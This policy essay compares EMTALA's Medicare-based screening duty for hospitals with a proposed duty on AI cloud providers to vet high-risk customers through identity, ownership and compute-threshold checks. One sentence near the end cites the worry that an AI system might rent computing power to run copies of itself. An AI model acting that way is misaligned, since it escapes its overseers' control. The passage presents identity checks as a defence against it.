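# Requiring AI cloud providers to screen high-risk customers: the EMTALA and Medicare model

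## Emergency rooms, Medicare and rented computing power

The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 (EMTALA) requires any US hospital that takes payment from Medicare and runs an emergency department to examine anyone who comes there and asks for care. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. EMTALA protects every patient, whether or not Medicare covers them, but it applies to a hospital only because the hospital has chosen to take part in Medicare. A similar arrangement could apply to companies that rent out computing power for artificial intelligence. Such a company would have to screen customers who might pose a serious risk, and would accept that duty because it needs something that the government, or an important supplier, can withhold.

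The legal device is the participation condition, a rule that binds an organisation only because it has chosen to take part in a programme, sell to a buyer or receive a benefit. A general command, such as a ban on tipping waste into rivers, applies to everyone. The participation condition might carry over from hospitals to computing, but the screening would have a different purpose. A doctor examines a patient to find out whether they need help, while a cloud company would examine a customer to find out whether they are a danger to other people, and might then turn them away.

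### Why Congress passed EMTALA

In the early 1980s some American hospitals refused patients who could not pay, or transferred them to public hospitals, sometimes before they were stable. This became known as patient dumping. In Dallas, emergency room transfers rose from 70 a month in 1982 to more than 200 a month in 1983, according to *A Brief Policy History of the Emergency Medical Treatment and Active Labor Act* (Johnson, 2026). In a fifty-state survey for the Children's Defense Fund, an advocacy group, Johnson and Sara Rosenbaum documented cases of hospitals refusing women in labour. Some gave birth in the car park, and others lost the baby or died.

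Nobody knew how common such cases were. Senator David Durenberger, one of the law's supporters, called the evidence "primarily anecdotal". In *Patient Dumping and EMTALA*, Hyman (1998) quotes this remark in a sceptical account of the law's origins. Hyman argues that an anecdote gives no basis for legislation until someone has established that it is true and typical.

A change in Medicare had made charity care harder for hospitals to afford. Until 1983, Medicare calculated what it owed a hospital after treatment, based on the hospital's costs. Congress then switched to fixed fees based on the diagnosis. The American College of Emergency Physicians, a professional society, argued in 1985 that the new system had eliminated the margin that hospitals had used to pay for treating the poor. Its statement appears in the House Judiciary Committee's *House Report No. 99-241, Part 3* (1985).

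Hospitals had duties toward emergency patients before EMTALA. Under the Hill-Burton Act of 1946, the federal government gave grants for building hospitals on the condition that they serve everyone living in the area, whether or not they could pay, as Kamoie (2004) describes in *EMTALA*. Rosenbaum, Siegel and Regenstein (2005), in *EMTALA and Hospital "Community Engagement"*, trace EMTALA partly to this condition, which regulations turned into an explicit duty to give emergency care in 1979. At least 22 states also had their own rules. But these earlier laws were poorly enforced and their standards were vague, as Liu (2010) wrote in *EMTALA* for the Congressional Research Service.

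Hill-Burton was also a participation condition, but its building grants were paid once, and after a hospital had spent its grant the government had no further payment to withhold. Medicare pays hospitals every year, which may partly explain why Hill-Burton was weaker than the 1986 law. Hill-Burton remained in force, and the HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal watchdog, later listed it alongside the 1986 law as a separate power over patient dumping.

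The new duty began as section 124 of a deficit-reduction bill that the House Ways and Means Committee approved in July 1985. That September, the House Judiciary Committee noted that neither chamber had held a hearing on the duty, so the committee had little evidence about the size of the problem. It worried that severe penalties would lead some hospitals, particularly in rural or poor areas, to close their emergency rooms. It therefore recommended deleting the bill's prison terms for doctors while keeping fines, lawsuits and the loss of a hospital's Medicare agreement. A rival amendment to drop the lawsuits too and order a study instead failed by 18 votes to 16. President Reagan signed the budget act on 7 April 1986, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 August.

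### Why the duty sits inside Medicare

The House Judiciary Committee noted that only hospitals with a Medicare agreement would have the duty, but that they would owe it to every patient. It did not explain the choice of Medicare. Rosenbaum and her co-authors later reconstructed the reasons. Congress had just tightened hospital payments and feared the consequences. The Ways and Means Committee wrote that "pressures for greater hospital efficiency" gave hospitals no licence to neglect their traditional responsibilities to the community. It made sense to attach the safeguard to the programme that was tightening payments.

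Medicare also had obvious leverage over hospitals. Rosenbaum and colleagues put its share of national hospital spending at more than 30%, though that figure is from the early 2000s, not 1985. Congress attached no money to the duty, so it cost the Treasury nothing, which suited a bill meant to cut the deficit. Writing twenty years later, Rosenbaum and colleagues interpret the duty as a quid pro quo for Medicare's financing of hospitals. Johnson writes that the details of how the House and Senate reached a bipartisan deal, and why the Reagan administration went along with it, are still not widely known.

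The choice of bill probably mattered too. Section 124 was in the Medicare part of a large budget package, whereas a separate federal law on emergency care would have had to pass Congress on its own.

Some people thought the duty was an overreach even in its conditional form. The emergency physicians objected that Medicare had started by paying the medical bills of the elderly and was now setting standards of care for everyone else. A lawyer at a Miami firm that represented health care providers believed that the federal government had never before tried to regulate directly how medical services are provided. Yet the physicians also told the committee that Congress could, if necessary, require hospitals to have emergency-care plans as a condition of Medicare payment. They were most alarmed by the prospect of criminal penalties in a bill that was moving too fast for anyone to examine.

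### How AI computing power reaches its users

Computing power for AI, or compute, comes mainly from large numbers of specialised chips working together. Several kinds of company help supply it. A chip maker such as Nvidia designs and sells the chips. A data centre owner supplies the building, electricity and cooling. A compute provider installs the chips and rents them out, usually over the internet. Some providers are hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Others are neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly buy AI chips and rent them out. A reseller may rent capacity from a provider and sell it to the customer who uses it.

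One company can hold several of these positions. Google designs AI chips, owns data centres, rents compute to others and trains its own models. In other cases, separate businesses own the data centre, own the chips and sign up the customer. A participation condition that binds one company in the chain does not automatically bind the next. The split also affects who can do the screening, because a provider that sells through a reseller may not know who the final user is, whereas an emergency department has its patient in the room.

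The most advanced AI models need data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). Developers often rent this computing power because such centres cost a great deal up front and benefit from economies of scale. The paper's definition of a compute provider covers firms that let customers decide what to run on the hardware. It excludes services that only give access to a finished model, so a person who types questions into a chatbot is not a compute customer. It also covers companies that mainly supply themselves, such as Meta, because otherwise an AI developer could escape the rules by calling its own use internal.

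### Why some researchers look to the provider

Governments that want rules for the most powerful AI systems have trouble checking compliance, because development happens largely inside private companies and regulators often depend on what those companies report about themselves. Heim and colleagues propose using compute providers as intermediaries between regulators and developers. They argue that developing frontier systems, the most capable of the day, takes so much compute that oversight can concentrate on the few customers whose jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and ordinary cloud users would notice little.

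The provider could then help by protecting models and data from theft, keeping records of who used how much compute, verifying who its customers are and some facts about what they run, and cutting off customers who break the rules. Providers already collect much of the necessary information to bill customers and run their machines. Heim and colleagues judge that a provider could probably use this data to distinguish training a large model from running a finished one, and to estimate how much compute the job used, without reading the customer's code. The data would not show what material a model was learning from or whether its developer had run a particular safety test.

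The paper lists several weaknesses. Customers may disguise what they are running. Developers may move to countries with looser rules, so the scheme depends on multiple governments adopting it together. AI companies also have close ties to hyperscalers. If a developer owns its data centres, or has a partnership with the company that does, the supposed intermediary is checking itself or a business partner.

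Governments already use private companies in this way in other industries. Airlines must verify passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them. Telecoms companies in some countries must retain data on their customers' activities, and banks must keep records and act against illicit money flows. Heim and colleagues draw on these precedents. In each, the law applies to a company because of the business it is in, whereas the EMTALA route would apply to a compute provider because of a bargain it has struck. The comparison with EMTALA is constructed to test whether a different legal device could impose a similar duty.

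### The five parts of a participation condition

A condition of this kind works only if somebody defines the duty precisely enough for an organisation to tell whether it has complied. Emergency physicians complained that the EMTALA bill did not explain what an "appropriate" screening examination was or who had to perform it. Doctors could at least rely on their profession's shared idea of an emergency, but a cloud company told to look out for high-risk customers would need the rule itself to define "high-risk".

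The model also requires a benefit that someone can withhold. For hospitals, this is Medicare payment, made under a contract called the provider agreement. For compute providers, possible benefits include federal contracts, federal land and funding, and the supply of chips, which comes from a private company rather than the government. The Hill-Burton experience suggests that benefits the recipient will need again the next year are preferable.

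The condition works only if the organisation depends on that benefit, because otherwise it can decline. Almost all American hospitals take Medicare, but HealthDay's *A 40-Year-Old Law Requires ERs to Treat Everyone Unless They Opt Out* (2026), which draws on reporting by the health news site STAT, describes a growing number of for-profit emergency room operators that do not. Nutex Health, a Houston company with 27 hospitals in 12 states, declines Medicare at most of them and so avoids the federal duty there. Patients report that such operators asked them for hundreds of dollars before examining them. A cloud company could avoid a screening duty in the same way if it could find its customers, money and chips elsewhere.

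Whoever sets the condition needs legal authority to do so. Congress wrote EMTALA into the Medicare statute, so the duty required legislation even though it was tied to a payment. An agency that wanted to add customer screening to its cloud contracts would have to find the authority in existing law or ask Congress for it. A chip maker would rely on its sales contracts.

Finally, someone has to be able to detect breaches. In the hospital case, the people harmed are often the best placed to notice. A patient turned away by a hospital knows it, and so does the second hospital that has to take the patient in. The House Judiciary Committee built on this with an amendment that gave both the right to sue. Compute screening would produce few such witnesses. When a provider skips a check and rents chips to a dangerous customer, the customer has no reason to complain, and the people at risk do not know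 about the rental. The enforcing body would have to look for breaches itself, in the provider's records or through audits.

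## The hospital screening duty and how Medicare enforces it

Congress put the screening duty in section 1867 of the Social Security Act, usually cited as 42 U.S.C. 1395dd. The Social Security Administration publishes the text as *Examination and Treatment for Emergency Medical Conditions and Women in Labor*. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, added the detail in a regulation, 42 CFR 489.24. Under these rules, a qualified member of staff must examine a person who arrives, and if the person has an emergency condition, the hospital must treat it or arrange a safe transfer. The examination has produced the most litigation, because Congress required it to be "appropriate" but, as the emergency physicians had complained, did not define the word.

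### Who triggers the duty

The duty starts when someone comes to the emergency department and asks for examination or treatment, or when another person asks on their behalf. It covers "any individual", whether or not Medicare insures them. The regulation, as reproduced in the eCFR's *Special responsibilities of Medicare hospitals in emergency cases* in July 2026, requires no request if a "prudent layperson" would think, from the person's appearance or behaviour, that they needed help, as when a man collapses at the door.

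Under CMS's rules, the screening duty extends beyond the hospital building. It covers anyone who asks for emergency care in the hospital's car park or on its driveway. It also covers patients in a hospital-owned ambulance, even before it arrives, unless local emergency protocols send the ambulance to another hospital. A hospital that has run out of staff or beds may tell an ambulance it doesn't own to go elsewhere, but if the crew drives onto hospital property anyway, the hospital must examine the patient.

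Whether a department counts as an emergency department depends largely on what it does, so a hospital cannot avoid the screening duty just by renaming the department. A department qualifies if the state licenses it as an emergency room, if the hospital presents it to the public as a place to get urgent care without an appointment, or if at least a third of its outpatient visits in the previous year were for such care.

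### From examination to transfer

The medical screening examination is meant only to determine whether the person has an emergency medical condition. Congress defined this as a condition with acute symptoms so severe that a lack of immediate medical attention could reasonably be expected to seriously endanger the patient's health, seriously impair bodily functions or cause serious dysfunction of an organ. A woman having contractions qualifies if there isn't time to transfer her safely to another hospital before the birth, or if the transfer might endanger her or the child.

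The hospital must screen patients using whatever its emergency department routinely has available, so a large teaching hospital must do more than a small rural one. *Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) 2002-15* (Zuabi, Weiss and Langdorf, 2016) cites a CMS worksheet that describes examinations ranging from a brief history and physical check to a complex process with a lumbar puncture, scans and specialist consultations. A light check is enough if the person clearly has a minor complaint.

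A hospital must not delay examination or treatment over questions about payment. It may register patients as usual and ask whether they have insurance, as long as this does not delay the examination or discourage them from staying. It may not ask an insurer to approve the care until it has examined the patient and begun any treatment they need. The hospital can bill for the care afterwards.

If the examination finds no emergency, the duty ends. If it finds one, the hospital must stabilise the patient within the limits of its staff and facilities, or transfer them. A patient is stable when their condition is unlikely to get materially worse during or because of the move. A woman in labour is stable once she has delivered the child and the placenta. Congress defined "transfer" to include sending someone home, so a hospital cannot avoid the transfer rules by discharging a patient. The duty also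 ends if the hospital admits the patient in good faith as an inpatient, or if the patient refuses care after hearing the risks.

A hospital may transfer an unstable patient only if the patient requests it in writing, knowing the risks, or a physician certifies that the expected benefits outweigh them. Either way, the hospital must first do what it can to reduce the danger and find a hospital that has room and agrees to take the patient. It must then send the patient with suitable staff, equipment and the medical records. If an on-call specialist refused to come in or failed to appear within a reasonable time, the records must include that doctor's name and address, which gives the receiving hospital evidence of a possible breach.

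A hospital with special facilities, such as a burn unit, must accept transfer patients who need those facilities if it has capacity. This applies even if it has no emergency department. Without this rule, a hospital could meet its duty to seek a transfer and still find no other hospital willing to take the patient.

### How the provider agreement carries the duty

The screening clause applies to any hospital that has an emergency department, and it does not mention a contract with Medicare. The link to Medicare is in the enforcement provisions, which apply fines and lawsuits to a "participating hospital", meaning one that has signed a provider agreement under section 1866 of the same Act.

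Section 1866 (42 U.S.C. 1395cc) lists what a hospital promises in that agreement. The main EMTALA promise is to adopt and enforce a policy that ensures compliance with the law. The regulations shorten this to an agreement "to comply with §489.24", which CMS quotes in its 2009 guidance to inspectors. The hospital also promises to keep transfer records for five years and to maintain a list of on-call doctors.

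A hospital that turns a patient away has therefore broken both a contract and a statute. CMS, as the other party to the contract, can end it. The statute separately allows fines and private lawsuits, whether or not CMS ends the contract. An injured patient can sue because Congress wrote that right into the statute. This matters for the cloud comparison because a condition that existed only in a contract would normally leave enforcement to the contracting agency.

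EMTALA protects patients outside Medicare. A similar screening condition on cloud providers that rent computing power to federal agencies would have to cover their private customers too, since the agencies are seldom the high-risk customers.

### What "appropriate" means in court

Federal appeals courts had to decide what patients could demand. In *Cleland v. Bronson Health Care Group* (1990), parents had taken their 15-year-old son to hospital with cramps and vomiting. The doctor diagnosed influenza and sent him home, but part of the boy's intestine had folded into itself, and he died within a day. The Sixth Circuit ruled against the family. It reasoned that an examination is appropriate if the hospital would have given the same one to any paying patient, and nobody had suggested that the boy was treated worse than others.

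The District of Columbia Circuit reached a similar result in *Gatewood v. Washington Healthcare Corporation* (1991). Doctors had told a man with pain in his chest and left arm that the problem was muscular, and he died of a heart attack the next day. The court held that EMTALA protected him even though he had full insurance, but that a wrong diagnosis did not breach the statute. The test was whether the hospital had departed from its standard screening procedure, regardless of its motive, whereas *Cleland* had put more weight on motive.

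In *Repp v. Anadarko Municipal Hospital* (1994), the Tenth Circuit agreed that a hospital breaches EMTALA when it fails to follow its own screening procedure, but held that trivial departures do not count. In *Summers v. Baptist Medical Center Arkadelphia* (1996), a doctor X-rayed the spine but not the chest of a man who had fallen from a tree stand, and another hospital later found serious chest injuries. The full Eighth Circuit held that this might be negligence, which state malpractice law covers, but that it did not breach EMTALA, because the hospital had not treated him differently from other patients it believed had the same symptoms.

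Zuabi and colleagues call this the comparability test and connect it to the statute's purpose of preventing discrimination. The test is practical for judges, who can compare one patient's treatment with the hospital's usual practice without deciding what good medicine would have been. It also keeps EMTALA from becoming a federal malpractice law, which would reach well beyond patient dumping.

Some courts have added a minimum standard. In *Correa v. Hospital San Francisco* (1995), the First Circuit required an examination reasonably calculated to identify critical conditions, as well as even treatment. The Supreme Court has not ruled on much of this. In *Roberts v. Galen of Virginia* (1999), it held that a patient who sues over a failure to stabilise does not have to prove an improper motive. Zuabi and colleagues read the decision as making hospitals liable regardless of intent, but the Court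 expressly left open whether a patient who sues over screening must prove an improper motive.

### The weakness of a duty based on a firm's own procedure

Under the comparability test, a hospital with a poor screening procedure can comply by giving everyone the same poor examination. A more ambitious procedure increases a hospital's legal risk, because staff can miss any of the extra steps and a patient's lawyer can then cite the omission. The exception in *Repp* for trivial variations reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

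In hospitals the consequences are probably mild. The standard of comparison is the examination the hospital gives its ordinary patients, including the well-insured ones it wants to attract. Those patients want a thorough examination and can sue for malpractice if they get a careless one, so a hospital that weakened its procedure for everyone to save money on the uninsured would harm its own business.

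Unlike hospital patients, who want to be screened, cloud customers want an account quickly and would rather not explain their business. The people a dangerous customer might harm are mostly not customers. If the law required only that a provider apply its normal check evenly, a provider could comply by asking every customer for a working credit card, and competition would push stricter providers towards that level. The law would therefore have to specify what the check must include at minimum.

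Requiring providers to screen customers evenly would still be worthwhile on top of this minimum. A provider may be tempted to approve its largest customer, or an AI developer in which it has invested, without proper screening. An auditor could find the exception by comparing that customer's file with others, without judging how dangerous the customer was.

The agencies that enforce EMTALA already look beyond a hospital's own procedure to the quality of the examination. On the CMS worksheet, the reviewing physician records whether the examination was sufficient to establish, with "reasonable clinical confidence", whether the patient had an emergency condition. One hospital had a policy of handing patients with a certain blood alcohol level over to the police. Staff sent two people who had taken overdoses to jail without adequate examination or treatment, and one of them soon took another overdose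 and needed intensive care. The hospital paid a penalty even though its staff had followed the policy. *Civil Monetary Penalties from Violations of the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act* (Ahmed, Reichert and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as a reminder that a hospital's own policies do not override the federal duty.

Still, most hospitals stay out of trouble by following their normal processes. *EDs Still Tagged with EMTALA Violations* (2016) quotes Robert Bitterman, an emergency physician and lawyer, as saying that violators "are usually doing something outside of their normal processes". The case of the jailed patients suggests that regulators also need a way to deal with a normal process that is itself at fault.

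### What happens after a complaint

Suppose a private hospital sends a man with chest pain across town to a public hospital without examining him. The patient can complain to CMS, and so can a nurse who saw him leave. The public hospital's provider agreement requires it to tell CMS or the state inspection agency if it has reason to think another hospital improperly sent it an unstable patient, and CMS guidance gives it 72 hours to do so. This puts the duty to report on the institution most likely to notice, though hospitals that rely on one another for referrals may still prefer to keep quiet.

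Congress also barred hospitals from penalising a doctor who refuses to authorise the transfer of an unstable patient, or any employee who reports a violation. In a cloud company, employees may be the only people who know that a colleague skipped a check, so protecting those who report violations could matter more than giving injured people the right to sue.

CMS usually sends state inspectors to the hospital. Under CMS's manual, they meet the managers, select cases, read records, interview staff and hold a closing meeting. A medical review and a written report of deficiencies follow. The inspectors can examine earlier cases as well as that of the man with chest pain.

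One of their main tools is the central log, where the hospital must record everyone who comes to the emergency department. Ahmed and colleagues found that staff often left patients out of the log when those patients had arrived with police officers and staff redirected them. The log is therefore least reliable for the people the hospital turned away. A compute provider would find it hard to leave a similar gap, because it needs usage records to bill its customers. An inspector could use those records to confirm that a customer existed, but not that the provider had screened them properly.

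If a case depends on medical judgement, outside doctors from a quality improvement organisation, a body under contract to Medicare, assess whether the patient had an emergency condition and whether the hospital had stabilised it. Their report must not include an opinion on whether the hospital broke the law, which CMS decides. The review takes five days when CMS is considering termination. Reviewers get at least 60 days before the inspector general imposes a fine. The government can skip the review if delay would endanger patients, and the inspector general does not need one if the hospital never examined the patient.

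If CMS finds a violation, it moves to end the hospital's provider agreement in 23 days if the problem puts patients in immediate jeopardy, or in 90 days otherwise. The hospital can halt this process with a plan to correct the deficiencies, which might include retraining staff or rewriting a procedure. *Examining EMTALA in the era of the patient protection and Affordable Care Act* explains that CMS ends its investigation if it accepts the plan. If the hospital does not make acceptable corrections, it may lose its Medicare payments, which could force it to close.

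The HHS Office of Inspector General can still impose a fine after CMS has accepted the plan. Congress set the maximum at $50,000 per violation, or $25,000 for hospitals with fewer than 100 beds. Adjustments have since raised the maximum to $136,886, according to Goodwin's *EMTALA, Abortion Restrictions, and Potential Increased Enforcement*, a law firm's briefing from August 2026. None of this money goes to the man with chest pain, who has to sue to get compensation. The public hospital can also sue for the cost of taking him in.

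| Who acts | Against whom | Possible result | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS | Hospital | End of the provider agreement | Hospital fails to correct the problem within 23 or 90 days |
| Inspector general | Hospital or doctor | Fine | Negligent violation |
| Inspector general | Doctor | Exclusion from Medicare and state health programmes | Gross and flagrant, or repeated, violation |
| Injured patient | Hospital | Damages under state injury law | Direct harm, and a claim within two years |
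| Another medical facility | Hospital | Compensation for financial loss | Direct loss, and a claim within two years |

### The enforcement record

The best national figures come from *Enforcement of the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act, 2005 to 2014* (Terp and colleagues, 2017), which used a CMS list of every EMTALA investigation in that period, obtained under freedom of information law. CMS conducted 4,772 investigations, and 2,118 of them (44%) led to a citation, a formal finding of deficiency. Of all hospitals with provider agreements, CMS investigated 43% and cited 27% over the decade.

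Hospital managers therefore faced a realistic prospect of investigation, even though there were only 1.7 citations for every million emergency visits. Violations may have been more common than citations, because inspectors mostly responded to complaints, and many patients would not have known that they had a right to an examination or where to report a refusal.

The share of hospitals cited each year fell from 5.3% to 3.2% during the period, even as emergency visits increased. Terp's team suggested that hospitals might have become more compliant, CMS less active, or emergency care better, according to USC Schaeffer Center's *More than a quarter of hospitals have been cited*. Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital compliance improves over 10-year period* reported that citations for administrative lapses, such as not keeping a central log, fell while those for clinical failures, such as improper screening,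 rose. A general loss of interest at CMS would probably have reduced both, so it seems more likely that hospitals got better at keeping their paperwork in order.

Hospitals break the law even where it is most explicit. Labour is the only condition named in the Act's title, and the Act defines stability separately for it. In *Penalties for Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act Violations Involving Obstetrical Emergencies*, Terp and colleagues found that 198 of the 2,118 citations concerned women in labour and another 97 concerned other obstetric emergencies.

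Fines were much rarer than citations. Zuabi and colleagues read every settlement in the inspector general's online archive from 2002 to early 2015. They found 192, worth about $6.4 million in total, and all but eight were with hospitals. The average hospital paid $33,435. Three quarters of the settlements involved a failure to screen. Only 30 of the 192 involved a hospital that had turned patients away because of their insurance or finances, the practice that had prompted the law.

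According to the study, 3.2% of investigations and 7.9% of confirmed violations ended in a fine. These figures are approximate, because the settlements go back to 2002 while the CMS figures for investigations start in 2004. An alternative count based on a journalists' database gave a share as high as 16%. On any of these counts, the financial threat was small. Averaged over 4,000 hospitals and thirteen years, the hospital fines come to less than $120 per hospital per year.

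The pace of penalties then seems to have slowed further. Ahmed and colleagues counted 260 penalties from 2002 to 2023, which implies about eight a year after the earlier study ended, down from fourteen a year. The comparison is rough because the two teams compiled their lists separately.

Settlements also varied by region. Zuabi and colleagues found 68 in the south-eastern region and none in the Pacific Northwest. The HHS Office of Inspector General had already found long delays, poor tracking of cases and wide variation between regions when it reviewed the enforcement process in 2001. That same year, the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, described difficulties with compliance, including overcrowded emergency rooms and unclear regulations. According to Zuabi and colleagues, the GAO has also criticised the inspector general's own enforcement as inconsistent and weak.

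### Changes in 2025 and 2026

On 2 July 2026 CMS proposed that private accreditors check part of hospitals' compliance with EMTALA. More than 80% of hospitals are accredited, and accreditors already inspect them against Medicare's general standards. Under the proposal, summarised in CMS's *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2026), these routine visits would also cover EMTALA's administrative requirements: the signs on the wall, the central log, the transfer records and the on-call list. CMS and the inspector general would keep sole authority over EMTALA's requirements for treating patients.

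CMS expects the change to reduce duplicate state investigations, whereas Goodwin's lawyers think it could lead to more enforcement. Both could be right, since a routine visit can uncover a missing log that nobody would have complained about. But accreditors would check the part of the law on which hospitals had already improved, not whether a patient had received a proper examination. CMS issued the final wider payment rule on 3 November 2026, with its main payment changes moderated but largely intact, as Muoio (2026) reported in *CMS' final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*. It is unclear whether the accreditation proposal survived.

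Accreditors have a conflict of interest because they depend on fees from the hospitals they inspect. In June 2026 CMS finalised a separate rule on accreditors' conflicts of interest, which restricts the consulting services they may offer and takes effect in June 2027. The Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *CMS Issues Final Rule to Strengthen Oversight of Health Care Accrediting Organizations* describes the rule. Private auditors of cloud companies would need similar limits if the companies chose and paid them.

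A dispute over abortion shows how much the meaning of the duty can change without a change to its text. In 2022 the Biden administration told hospitals that they must provide an abortion when a patient needed one to be stabilised, even where state law banned it. A federal appeals court held this guidance unlawful in 2024. The Supreme Court took up a related case from Idaho that year but dismissed it without deciding the main question. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025. EMTALA overrides state law only where the two directly conflict, and Goodwin's lawyers describe its effect on abortion bans as unresolved.

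What hospitals had to do to "stabilise" a patient thus depended partly on who was in office. A cloud condition with a vague phrase such as "high-risk customer" could be reinterpreted in the same way. An administration could widen the phrase to cover customers it disliked, or narrow it until the duty required little. Putting the criteria in the statute would give companies more certainty, but Congress would have to update them as the technology changed.

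### Why CMS so rarely ends an agreement

CMS hardly ever carries out its threat to end a provider agreement. Hospitals received more than 2,000 citations in ten years, and the usual outcome was a correction plan. Zuabi and colleagues found no report of a hospital losing federal funding in the settlements they read, but that evidence is limited because the settlement archive records the inspector general's fines, while CMS handles terminations.

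Terminations may be rare because the threat of losing Medicare is enough to make hospitals comply. A hospital that could close without Medicare has a strong reason to produce an acceptable plan before the deadline, and CMS ends its participation only if it fails to make corrections.

Alternatively, the penalty may be too severe to use. Ending an agreement may close the hospital, and its emergency patients would then have to travel further. The law would then hurt the people it is supposed to protect, as the House Judiciary Committee had feared. Hospital managers can work this out, and if they doubt that CMS will carry out the threat, they can offer a modest plan and expect CMS to accept it.

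Terp's 2,118 citations went to 1,498 hospitals, so 620 citations (29%) were repeat citations of the same hospital within ten years. Correction plans did not always produce lasting compliance, and hospitals with repeat citations usually kept their Medicare agreements. But a busy emergency department sees so many patients that even a well-run one may violate the rules more than once. To tell whether repeat citations reflect weak correction plans or high patient volume, it would help to know how many plans CMS rejected, and whether hospitals that faced the 23-day deadline did better afterwards than those with 90 days.

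The two explanations can both be true at different stages. Once CMS has found a violation, the deadline gives managers a strong reason to repair their procedures. Before that, the threat probably has less effect on what staff do on a crowded night, because an investigation is unlikely and will probably end in a correction plan, with a small chance of a modest fine. Higher fines would fill some of the gap between a correction plan and the loss of all Medicare payments.

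A government that made customer screening a condition of its cloud contracts could face the same problem as CMS. If an agency ran its own systems on a provider's machines, ending the contract would disrupt the agency's work as well as punish the provider. The government would need smaller penalties it was willing to use, such as fines or a temporary bar on new contracts while existing services continued.

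## What compute providers would screen for, and how

A compute provider would screen its customers to protect other people, so those customers would behave differently from patients, and people would discover different mistakes.

A patient with chest pain wants the doctor to find the cause and will describe the pain as accurately as possible. A customer who plans to misuse rented chips will try to look ordinary, and has time to prepare, perhaps by setting up a company or borrowing someone else's identity. The financial incentives also differ, because a hospital loses money on uninsured patients and is tempted to find a reason to send them away, while a compute provider is tempted to find a reason to accept almost anyone who pays.

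Compute screening needs a way for customers to appeal, because a provider that wrongly flags a legitimate company might halt its work for weeks or pass its details to the government. EMTALA never needed one, because few patients object to an examination, and examining a healthy person too thoroughly wastes only an hour and some money.

CMS relies largely on complaints to enforce EMTALA, and patients complain when a hospital has screened them too little. Cloud customers would instead complain about too much screening, so a regulator that relied on their complaints would hear almost entirely that the checks were too strict, and would probably relax them over time.

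### Who counts as high-risk

American proposals have focused on several kinds of customer. One is the hacker abroad who rents servers to attack American targets. Another is the Chinese company that rents advanced chips because it cannot legally buy them. Some researchers also want to know about anyone, American or foreign, who is training a model powerful enough to be dangerous. A provider can look for the hacker and the Chinese company by asking who its customers are, but to find the developer it has to know what the customer is using the chips for, which passports and company registers don't show.

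In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed an early scheme that tried to cover both what providers would screen for and how. They borrowed the know-your-customer (KYC) rule from banking, which requires a bank to check who a client is before doing business with them. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim wanted the government to define "high-risk" profiles and require providers to report customers who matched them and used more than a certain amount of computing.

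Egan and Heim note that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had already called in 2023 for KYC-inspired techniques to make AI development more accountable. Support from one of the largest providers is some evidence that the checks are workable. It is weaker evidence that they are cheap, because Microsoft can spread the cost of a compliance department over far more customers than a small rival can.

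The most detailed version came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that every US company renting out computing infrastructure run a written customer identification programme. The text of the rule, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), shows what each step of a check might involve.

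### Identity, ownership and government lists

Under the proposed rule, a provider would collect a foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment. It would also record the IP addresses the customer used to manage the account, with the date and time of each visit. Before opening the account, the provider would have to verify the customer's identity, through documents or other methods, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. This is much more than providers had been doing. Commenters on an earlier notice told BIS that providers collected no uniform set of data, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method.

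The rule applied only to foreign customers, but a provider would have to question every customer to find out which ones were foreign. It could not simply believe a customer who claimed to be American.

The provider would also ask for a customer's beneficial owners, since it can learn little about who controls a company from its name. The proposed rule defined these as people who exercise substantial control over the customer or who own at least 25% of it. If a foreign buyer set up a company in Delaware to rent chips, the company would count as American, but the provider would still have to identify its foreign owner. Five foreign partners with 20% each would fall below the ownership threshold, so the provider would catch them only if it could tell that one of them controlled the company. Customers would have to tell the provider about new owners, and the provider would periodically check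 that its information was still accurate.

Once it has the names, a provider can compare them with government lists. Egan and Heim suggested barring companies on the Entity List from renting computing power above a threshold. The list is BIS's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American technology. A list check is quick, but a company registered last week will not be on any list, so the check will catch it only if the provider has traced it to an owner who is listed.

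Commerce also wanted the power to impose "special measures". After an investigation, it could order providers to refuse or restrict a foreign person who had a pattern of using American servers for cyberattacks, or customers from a whole country if a significant number of people there were doing so. A measure against a country would be easy for providers to apply but would shut out many customers who had done nothing wrong.

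Egan and Heim mention another reason to require a verified legal identity. An AI system might try to rent computing power, for instance to run copies of itself. Requiring a real person or company behind every account makes that harder.

### How much computing a customer uses

Identity checks on every customer are expensive, and most customers could not train a dangerous model if they wanted to. Egan and Heim therefore proposed a threshold based on the total number of calculations a customer performs. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. Providers bill customers by the chip-hour, which they can convert into FLOP:

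total FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of that peak actually achieved

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the customer's software achieves 40% of that peak, for a total of about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider knows the number of chips, the rental period and the peak speed from its bills and the chip's specifications, but it may have to guess the percentage achieved. If it assumed that the chips ran at full speed, it would get 7.8 × 10²⁵. With a threshold of 5 × 10²⁵, the customer would be over the threshold at full speed but under it at 40%. A rule would have to specify which percentage to use, or a provider that wanted to keep a customer out of the scheme could choose a low one.

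The threshold would also need revision, because a fixed number lets more dangerous models through as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. Egan and Heim wanted the government to reassess the threshold regularly with the industry. Commerce left the number out of its proposed rule and planned to publish the technical conditions separately, updating them as necessary. This would be quicker than amending the rule, but a provider could not tell in advance how many more of its customers the next update would cover.

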